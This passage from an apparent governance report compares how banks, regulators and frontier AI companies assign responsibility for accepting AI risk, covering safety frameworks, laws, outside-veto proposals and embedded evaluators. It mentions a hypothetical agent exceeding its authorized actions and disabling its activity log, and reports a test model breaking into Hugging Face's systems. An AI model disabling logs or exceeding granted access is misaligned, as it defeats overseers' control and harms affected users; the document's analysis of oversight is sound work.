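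The change on early use matters more for the agent. The old text's main example was a shortage of data, which concerns the model. An "urgent business need" depends on the market, and the owner is the person most likely to claim one. A competitor's launch next week might qualify. The Federal Reserve still expects a bank that goes ahead to give more attention to the model's limitations, inform the relevant people and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. But it no longer mentions a timeline for finishing the validation, so a temporary arrangement could become permanent by default.

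The definition of model risk is narrower too. In 2011 it meant the potential for "adverse consequences", which included poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation as well as financial loss. It now means the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. The 2011 examples were also mostly about harm to the bank, and other laws protect its customers. But a model owner reading the new text literally would count a customer's deleted archive only if it cost the bank money, whereas an authorizing official in a federal agency has to count harm to people outside the agency.

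The agencies also gave the guidance less weight. It sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. A footnote adds that regulators may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The old text was formally guidance too, but according to American Banker, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had concluded that it counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agency rules. An examiner who thinks a bank's reviewers are too weak now has to show that the result is unsafe, unsound or illegal, which is harder than showing that a role is missing.

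### Generative and agentic AI after the exclusion

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because they consider it "novel and rapidly evolving", but other AI models remain in scope. If the filter in the example is a conventional statistical classifier, the guidance covers it but not the agent it is supposed to restrain.

Banks still have obligations for the agent. The agencies say a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything outside the guidance. Stanley (2026) writes in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that the pace of AI may make definitive guidance impractical, but that banks still have to deal with the risks. The American Banker piece asks whether a bank could name, without making a phone call first, the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes. The old rules gave banks a starting point, although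 regulators wrote them for single models, not for networks of agents that pass work to one another.

By June 2026, regulators had still begun to ask about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to Pape (2026), *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. Later that month, state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies' exclusion, according to Pape (2026), *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

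In April the agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the request would come "in the near future", but the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence". Following an executive order, the OCC uses this term for the technologies that the government previously called artificial intelligence. The framework suggests that examiners look at what could go wrong, how much the system can do by itself and how closely people oversee it, rather than how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By this reasoning, the agent's access to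 files and email matters more than the quality of the model inside it.

This framework brings back ownership as an option. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, boards and senior managers "may" identify accountable executives and use-case owners, and banks may give someone the authority to approve a system at important stages of its life cycle. A use-case owner suits the agent better than a model owner, because the same model could be harmless when it summarizes meetings and dangerous when it can delete folders. The approval stages would also fill the gap in the 2011 rules about who approves a system. But the framework creates no new expectations for banks and doesn't require a separate risk tolerance for AI, so a bank would have to put the limit of 50 unauthorized actions under an existing heading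 such as operational risk.

### Britain and Canada

British and Canadian regulators have kept AI within their rules on model risk. Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. Its five principles cover identifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and reducing the remaining risk. Boards approve the framework and decide how much model risk the bank will accept, and individual models have owners, much as under the 2011 US guidance.

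The PRA goes further than the Americans did in one respect, requiring a bank to give overall responsibility for its model risk framework to a named executive under the Senior Managers Regime, which makes senior individuals answerable to the regulator. That executive answers for the system of ownership and review, while the business still answers for its own models. If the agent deleted a customer's archive, the PRA could ask the owner's unit why it launched the agent and ask the executive why nobody stopped it. The executive doesn't have to approve every model, so the requirement is still weaker than requiring an authorizing official's signature.

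Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its final revised Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers federally regulated insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods. OSFI scales its expectations to the model's risk, so a bank could apply lighter controls to a meeting summarizer than to the agent. From May 2027, a bank that runs the agent in both Toronto and New York will have to manage it as a model in Toronto, even though the US model guidance doesn't cover it.

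## Frontier AI companies: executives decide on the advice of safety staff

Top executives at frontier AI companies usually decide whether to release a model after hearing from safety staff, but they may not need the staff's agreement. Under the 2011 banking rules, control staff could restrict a model that its owner wanted to use. OpenAI's safety advisers, by contrast, can only make recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee accepts the residual risk. Anthropic's chief executive shares the decision with a safety officer.

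The companies describe these arrangements in safety frameworks, which are published policies on the risks they test for and the conditions for release. They wrote the frameworks for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so the rules are of limited help with ordinary product faults.

### OpenAI: the chief executive or a designee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, covers every frontier model the company plans to release and some agents that only its staff use. Staff run automated tests on the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model is capable enough to need safeguards, they also write a Safeguards Report on the ways severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains.

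The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company, reviews both reports. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. Its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks", and can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it.

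The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, and the person they advise decides whether to reappoint them.

Only the board can reverse the decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee can also delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. A delay is more useful than a reversal, because the company can't undo harm users have already suffered.

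For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasoning for the decision, with redactions where necessary. Employees can ask for a summary of the advisers' recommendation. An outsider would learn why the company released a model, but not necessarily whether the advisers had objected.

### Anthropic: two people approve a report

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Its main approval is for a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which covers all of its publicly released models and some internal ones. In-house experts draft the report, and other staff, usually with some trusted outsiders, check it for weak methods and missing evidence.

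The report and the internal feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide together whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether any deployment or development plans that depend on it can go ahead. Anthropic has not published a rule for what happens if they disagree. Since both must approve, the officer seems to have something close to a veto, which OpenAI's advisers lack.

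How much that is worth depends on who holds the post. In 2024 Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Someone so senior can stand up to a chief executive, but also has a large stake in the company's success. A bank regulator would probably be satisfied with that much influence but worry about the incentives.

After the two have approved a report, they send it with their decision and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance. The board and the Trust are normally only informed, but both must approve the report if the decision to go ahead relied heavily enough on a "marginal risk" argument for it to have played a "major role". Such an argument holds that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose much the same risk. Almost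 any developer could use it to justify almost any release, so it makes sense to take the decision away from the executives when they rely on it. The rule's weak point is that the policy leaves judgment calls about its interpretation, including what counts as "major", to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of the two people the rule is supposed to check.

Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model, so it can release a model between reports. The officer still approves relevant deployment decisions, and Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. For some models that only its own staff use, Anthropic reviews the decision afterwards, in the next Risk Report. By contrast, an authorizing official must sign before a federal system is switched on.

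### Six companies compared

The table adds the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, which the companies may have revised since. "Unclear" means the framework doesn't settle the point.

| Company and version | Evidence and advice | Who decides | Delegation | Who can overrule | Test for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | In-house experts draft; other staff and usually some outsiders comment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Unclear | Board and Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Benefits justify the risks |
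| OpenAI, April 2025 | Staff write two reports; Safety Advisory Group recommends | Chief executive or designee | Yes | Board | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable | A corporate governance body | Unclear | Unclear | The safety case is adequate |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff assess the model and recommend deployment | Executive officers responsible for AI governance | Yes | Board has oversight | Risk is low or medium, and benefits outweigh what remains |
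| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with reviewers from several disciplines | "A leadership team" | Unclear | Unclear | Risk is reduced to a moderate level |
| xAI, August 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Scores on particular tests, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI identify the decision-maker precisely enough for an outsider to work out who it was. Microsoft names a class of executives and lets them delegate. Meta refers to "a leadership team", which could be almost any group of senior people. xAI planned to assign a risk owner to areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control, but a risk owner doesn't necessarily have the authority to approve a release.

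The tests also differ between companies. xAI's limit on restricted queries is the easiest to check, although a model could pass and still be dangerous in ways the queries don't cover. The Microsoft and Anthropic tests allow benefits to offset risk. OpenAI's framework focuses on whether safeguards are sufficient, which leaves a lot to judgment even though it sounds stricter. Each company estimates the risk itself, and Microsoft and Anthropic also estimate the benefits.

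### The 200 actions under these frameworks

None of this determines who accepts the agent's 200 unauthorized actions a day. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, covers severe harm, including risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. At $50 an action, the agent causes $3.65 million of harm a year, which is far below $1 billion and spread over many small incidents. Anthropic limits its policy to harms such as existential threats and the destabilization of global systems.

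If the agent were built on a new frontier model, the company would have to put it through this process, but the advisers would ask whether it could help cause a catastrophe. They could approve it without assessing the risk of misdirected emails. Someone would still have to accept that risk under a different policy, and the agent's record would have to name that person.

Suppose instead that in a few test sessions the agent switched off its activity log before it acted. That could mean the model was evading human control, a risk covered by OpenAI's second policy. The Safety Advisory Group might find the safeguards inadequate and recommend waiting two months for the fix. The chief executive could agree, or accept the risk and release the agent the same day. The board's committee could review that decision, but OpenAI's published procedure doesn't require anyone to tell the committee about the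 rejected advice before the release.

### The case for deciding at the top

The main argument for this arrangement is that only someone at the top can weigh safety against everything else. The safety team can estimate how likely the agent is to hide its actions, but it may know little about the company's cash, waiting customers, or a competitor about to launch something worse. The chief executive can also speed up a fix, for instance by moving engineers from another product so that it takes three weeks instead of two months. OpenAI makes the same person responsible for accepting residual risk and funding the safeguards, which gives that person both the accountability and the authority a risk owner needs.

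Anthropic's view of competition adds to this argument. It says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe. This belief is convenient for a company that wants to release its model, but if it is right, a decision about one model depends partly on what rivals will do, and a safety tester has no special knowledge of that.

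A second argument is that advisers are franker when they don't also decide. If the Safety Advisory Group could block the agent, the product team would lobby its members, who would share the blame for two months of lost revenue. They might be tempted to call a serious fault moderate to avoid a fight. An adviser with no veto can report the worst interpretation of the evidence and let the executive decide how to respond.

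This is plausible, but OpenAI's rules work against it. Advisers who depend on the chief executive for reappointment have a reason to be tactful. OpenAI also asks the group to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. The business cost of a delay could therefore count twice, first when the advisers make their recommendation and again when the chief executive decides.

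### Advice without a veto

One objection is that the people with the most to gain from a release can overrule the people who warn against it. The chief executive answers to investors for revenue and growth. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent of the federal rule that bars system owners from accepting their own systems' risk, so the chief executive could designate the head of a product about to launch to accept that product's risk.

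Delegation makes this worse. An authorizing official must sign personally, but at OpenAI and Microsoft a lower-ranking designee may accept a serious risk. Executives of large companies can't study every release, and a designee may understand the model better. But the argument for deciding at the top depends on the chief executive's wide view of the company, which a designee may lack.

Executives sometimes hold a model back, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but such cases don't show how often executives approve a release against the advice of safety staff. To show this, a company could publish how many recommendations it received and how many it rejected, without revealing anything about the models.

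The board can step in only if directors learn of the disagreement in time. OpenAI gives the committee "visibility into processes", which could mean anything from receiving a quarterly briefing to attending the meeting. Requiring the committee to see every rejected recommendation before release would take little effort and preserve the chief executive's authority. Anthropic comes closer to this by sending the internal feedback to its board and the Trust, although normally after the decision.

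Safety staff also need good evidence to give good advice. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The team may only have been reorganized, but if the Financial Times is right, the advisers lost the specialists best placed to tell them that a model was dangerous.

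A more serious problem came up that summer, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing it. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company has since required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to the computing needed. The breach happened before anyone had to approve a release, so a veto over releases would not have prevented it. The relevant decision was to run the model without monitoring, and people may not have thought of that as accepting a risk.

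### How the published frameworks scored

In December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which grades twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

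One researcher did the initial assessment of the governance criteria, and another did it for the other three areas. Two more checked the results for consistency. A criterion scored 0% if the framework didn't mention it, 50% if the framework covered it moderately well, and 100% if the coverage was exemplary. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

The governance criteria cover decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. Under decision-making, the graders look for a named owner for each major risk and a set procedure for deciding whether to go ahead. Under advice and challenge, they look for an executive dedicated to risk. The table also gives the scores for risk analysis and evaluation, because that area covers whether the company has defined how much risk it will accept.

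| Company | Overall | Governance | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 7% |
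| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% |

Anthropic's lead comes from governance and its treatment of risks. Excluding governance, OpenAI averages about 33% and Anthropic about 29%. On the criterion for a dedicated executive risk officer, Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without much detail, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on involving internal auditors.

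Low governance scores are harder to excuse than the others. A weak score on risk analysis may reflect the state of the science, because nobody yet knows how to measure some risks from frontier models. But naming an executive or giving auditors a role requires no scientific advance. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied its peers' best practice on each governance criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

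All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Without a measurable limit, no one can show that an executive signed off on too much risk. In the agent example, the company had a tolerance of 50 unauthorized actions a day, so everyone could see that 200 was too many.

The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, which may be more or less than they do in practice. As an example of poor follow-through, Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card despite committing in its framework to share evaluation results. Rankings also depend on what graders count. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, while the website AI Lab Watch, which looks at practices beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The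 study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Readers can check the scores against the study's published reasoning.

### Anthropic and OpenAI since the study

The grades for the top two companies are out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. Anthropic now says it cannot commit on its own to following its strictest recommendations. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

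Under the old policy, a missing safeguard was supposed to stop the model, whatever the chief executive thought of the benefits. Now the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to judge whether the benefits justify the risk, so they have much more discretion and their signatures matter more.

Anthropic has added some checks in return. According to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026), since April the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, has had to approve the reviewers, and has received regular briefings. An outside reviewer can criticize the decision in public but can't reverse it.

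In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The reasons were the Hugging Face breach and signs that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest level, Critical, for cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed that rating under the existing framework on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, although it had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

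In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) run continues. This would move a formal check to an earlier stage, where the Hugging Face breach suggests one is needed. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this, and by early December it does not appear to have published a replacement for the 2025 text. Until it does, the rule that the chief executive or a designee accepts residual risk remains in effect.

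### What the law requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains the most detailed legal rules on who should be responsible. The Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these rules, and Meta declined to sign.

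The Code is concerned with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. It divides responsibility for that risk into four parts, and a company can satisfy this requirement by assigning them as follows:

- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages the risk.
- Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as research or product development, own it.
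- A different executive, who doesn't run those activities, supports and monitors the work on risk.
- Internal auditors or a similar party check that the whole system is adequate.

This is close to the banking model. The head of product would own the agent's systemic risks, and a chief risk officer with no stake in its launch would monitor them. Separating these roles addresses the conflict of interest that OpenAI's framework doesn't resolve. But the chief risk officer's role is to monitor and support, and the Code doesn't give that officer a veto.

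Companies must also set criteria in advance, with a safety margin, for accepting a systemic risk, and may go ahead only if the risk meets them. If it doesn't, they have to take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting the model. The Code doesn't specify which executive decides whether the risk is acceptable, so a company could follow every rule on responsibility and still let its chief executive decide alone.

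Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company will not deploy a model without further safeguards if residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why, along with foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. Later readers can use these conditions to decide when to reopen the decision. For the agent, such a condition might be a filter catch rate below 85%.

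The document gives much less detail about responsibility. OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary, is responsible for complying with the Code, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. For further detail, OpenAI refers readers to the appendix that gives final decisions to the parent company's chief executive or designee. OpenAI doesn't explain in the public document whether the Irish directors could stop a release in Europe that the chief executive had approved. Nor does it name the executives who own and monitor the risk, although it may do so in the fuller version that signatories give to the EU's AI Office.

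California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the company. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The framework must also describe the internal governance that ensures this happens. The law doesn't require a named official, a separation between owner and reviewer, or a veto for safety staff.

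The California law makes a company's own promises enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer has promised that two people will approve each Risk Report and only one does, the state could have a case. It would be harder to prove that a developer broke a promise of review by "leadership", so the law gives companies some reason to stay vague. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

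The size of the penalty matters too. At ten cents a session and a million sessions a day, the company with the agent would lose about $6 million by waiting two months for the fix. If its framework required the wait and it released anyway, it would still be $5 million ahead after paying the maximum penalty for one violation, not counting any lawsuits or damage to its reputation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's law. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature first passed would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Regulators would have known whom to contact, but the person who ensures that a company follows its procedure doesn't necessarily accept the risk on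 its behalf.

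## The case for a decision-maker outside the company

Executives can accept a risk to their own company, but many of the people a frontier model could hurt have no connection to that company. Some critics conclude that someone independent must be able to stop a release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators in, but those evaluators have no power to stop anything.

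### From harm to an outside veto

An AI system can harm people who never chose to use it. When the AI agent emails a client list to a stranger, the clients suffer. If a frontier model helped someone build a biological weapon, most of the victims would have no connection to the company, and nobody gave its chief executive the right to accept that risk for them.

Insiders also gain from the release, even those who review it. At a frontier company, the safety staff may own shares.

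The last premise is that no company can slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the industry must improve its models more slowly, and that this requires coordination between companies and eventually between governments. According to the think tank IFP, over 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that money already committed makes slowing harder, citing an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in eleven months.

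Harm to outsiders and gains to insiders are reasons for an outside check at any company, even one with no competitors, while competition is a reason for a rule that binds several companies at once. If an outsider could stop releases at only one company, its rivals would release anyway. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this, and want the power to stop releases to take effect only after a set number of companies have signed up. A single company can still hold back its own release, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for anyone else, though this could not slow the industry.

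Another possible remedy is to make the company pay for all the harm it causes, which would give it a strong reason to turn down bad releases itself. That might work for misdirected emails, but a catastrophe would bankrupt the company long before it had paid everyone, and money cannot undo deaths. The case for an outside veto is therefore much stronger for huge, irreversible harms than for the agent's 200 unauthorized actions a day.

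### What *Who Can Say No?* proposes

Control, as Rosenbacke and colleagues define it, requires identifiable people or institutions that can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while this can still change the outcome. They must also answer for failing to do so. The ability to warn, audit or recommend isn't enough. By this definition OpenAI's safety advisers don't have control, because they can't stop a release. An off switch isn't enough either, unless someone has the information, authority, independence and time to use it.

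The authors want every organization that builds, funds, regulates or deploys frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organization can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside the organization reviews the decision, and what power do they have if they disagree?
- What happens if AI systems develop new ones too quickly for people to review them?

A checkable answer must name a person and include a date, a figure that outsiders can measure, and a stop that has been either used or tested in front of an independent observer. A company that has neither used nor tested a stop should say so. OpenAI could point to GPT-6.1 Astra as a stop it has used, but its framework gives final decisions to a job title, not a named person. Rosenbacke and colleagues find it most informative to count how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. US bank regulators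 suggested a similar test in 2011 for whether reviewers had any influence.

Companies would also write a record before each consequential decision, covering the evidence, any challenge, who decided and whether anyone could still undo the decision. They would add the outcome later. A release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, so they would record earlier ones too, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. The public would see a summary. Only an outside supervisor would see the evidence and the names of those who objected, so that a junior employee could object safely. If an executive overrode a warning, the executive's name would be public.

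Each AI agent would need an entry with an owner, a one-line purpose, no more permissions than the purpose requires, and an expiry date. The agent would stop on that date unless someone renewed it. This is stricter than putting an expiry date on the risk acceptance alone, because an agent that everyone forgot about would switch off.

If a decision turned out badly, reviewers would ask whether the decision-maker had disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. If they judged by the outcome alone, executives might behave like surgeons who refuse very sick patients to keep their death rates low.

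The supervisor would be a team inside each frontier company with the same access as employees, independent funding and the authority to halt a short, published list of actions. The list might include training runs above a compute threshold, releases above a capability threshold, and running autonomous agents outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment). A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The person who could order a halt would not report to the chief executive.

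To address concerns about speed, the supervisor would record how long a model took to build and how long an independent team took to review it. The length of a review doesn't determine whether a model is safe. A greater concern in the proposal is "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on its next model before reviewers have dealt with serious findings about the last one. Each company would announce in advance which checks it must finish before its next big step.

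The change would come in three steps: publication, a contract and a law. Any company could publish its records, its clocks and a list of who holds which powers next week, without telling rivals anything about its technology. A contract would then give an outsider the power to stop. A law would bind companies that refuse to sign or later try to leave. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only for publication now.

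Publication is easy to adopt, but until a contract creates the supervisor, nobody outside the company can read the full record, so the public can't tell whether the published summary is fair. The plan for the independent body is also unsettled. In the main text, the body hears concerns that the company hasn't resolved and can extend an emergency stop. In an appendix, it only judges companies' published answers and does not inspect models, so it would be poorly placed to decide whether a stop should continue.

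The paper lists fifty older safeguards, from football referees to two-key missile launches, but the authors offer them as illustrations, not as proof that the design would work for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

### Why an evaluator is not a supervisor

Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent when he proposed evaluators inside AI companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that an evaluator who can see everything but has no power to stop any of it is an auditor. Bank supervisors are funded by the state or a levy, so a bank that dislikes their findings can't stop paying them. They can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and the bank knows the sequence in advance. As a last resort, they can freeze a product or withdraw the bank's license.

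Supervisors rarely use the strongest powers, but those powers make the weaker ones effective. A bank takes a warning seriously because it expects an order if it ignores the warning. If an evaluator warns an AI company about the agent's filter, the company can still launch on schedule. The evaluator can publish the warning, which may embarrass the company, but by then the agent may already be in use.

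An outside regulator may have the power to intervene but not use it. The Swiss bank regulator, FINMA, had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Bank supervisors also don't usually approve each new product, so their example supports the case for an outsider who can intervene, but not necessarily for one who signs off on every release.

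Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the New York clearing house as a precedent for starting with a contract. Before the United States had a central bank, this club of banks examined its members and could expel them. The banks had good reason to police one another, since a run on one could spread to the rest. AI companies would also suffer from a rival's disaster, mainly through new regulation and lost trust, but they might gain the rival's customers. They therefore have a weaker reason to give an outsider real power over all of them.

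### Embedded evaluators in practice

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check its safety practices, report incidents and assess how it trains models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

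Anthropic was the first to provide this access, and in October it began giving it to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' conclusions, but it can redact confidential information.

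METR published its first results on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers still have to trust METR on much of the evidence, but that is better than having to trust Anthropic.

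The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) partly disagreed with the company. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider without this access would have struggled to make that judgment. But METR published the review nearly four months after 15 July, the kind of delay the two clocks are supposed to reveal. Since METR considered the risk low, the case doesn't show what would happen if METR wanted a model stopped.

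OpenAI's version is narrower. In September it published principles for outside assessors that include time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, named four organizations:

- Apollo Research, which will send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers.
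- METR, which will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce, which has a six-week pilot on OpenAI's internal tests of model behavior, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, which will study the models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo Research can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable.

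*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms. It welcomes the program and the choice of evaluators but argues that the program falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agree. An evaluator who may examine only one training run can't discover that the worst problem is in another.

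| | Bank supervisors | Embedded evaluators, late 2026 | Supervisor in *Who Can Say No?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | The state or a levy | No settled system | A pooled fund |
| Access | Inside the bank | Employee-like at Anthropic; agreed projects at OpenAI | Employee-like |
| Strongest power | Withdrawing a license | Publishing conclusions, with redactions | Stopping a training run, a release or an agent |
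| Basis | Law | Agreement with the company | Contract, then law |

The industry's view leaves the decision inside the company. The Frontier Model Forum, a group of frontier developers, describes developers as judging whether residual risk is acceptable, with outside assessments to "complement and support" the process. Even Apollo Research, one of the new evaluators, is wary of this arrangement. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

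### The US government's stop in June 2026

The US government has already stopped two frontier models, but not through the review process it had just announced. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order for a framework that would let the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Ten days later, in the afternoon, Anthropic received a directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, which it had released that week, and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had taken both models offline by that night.

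The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company disabled the models for every customer (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

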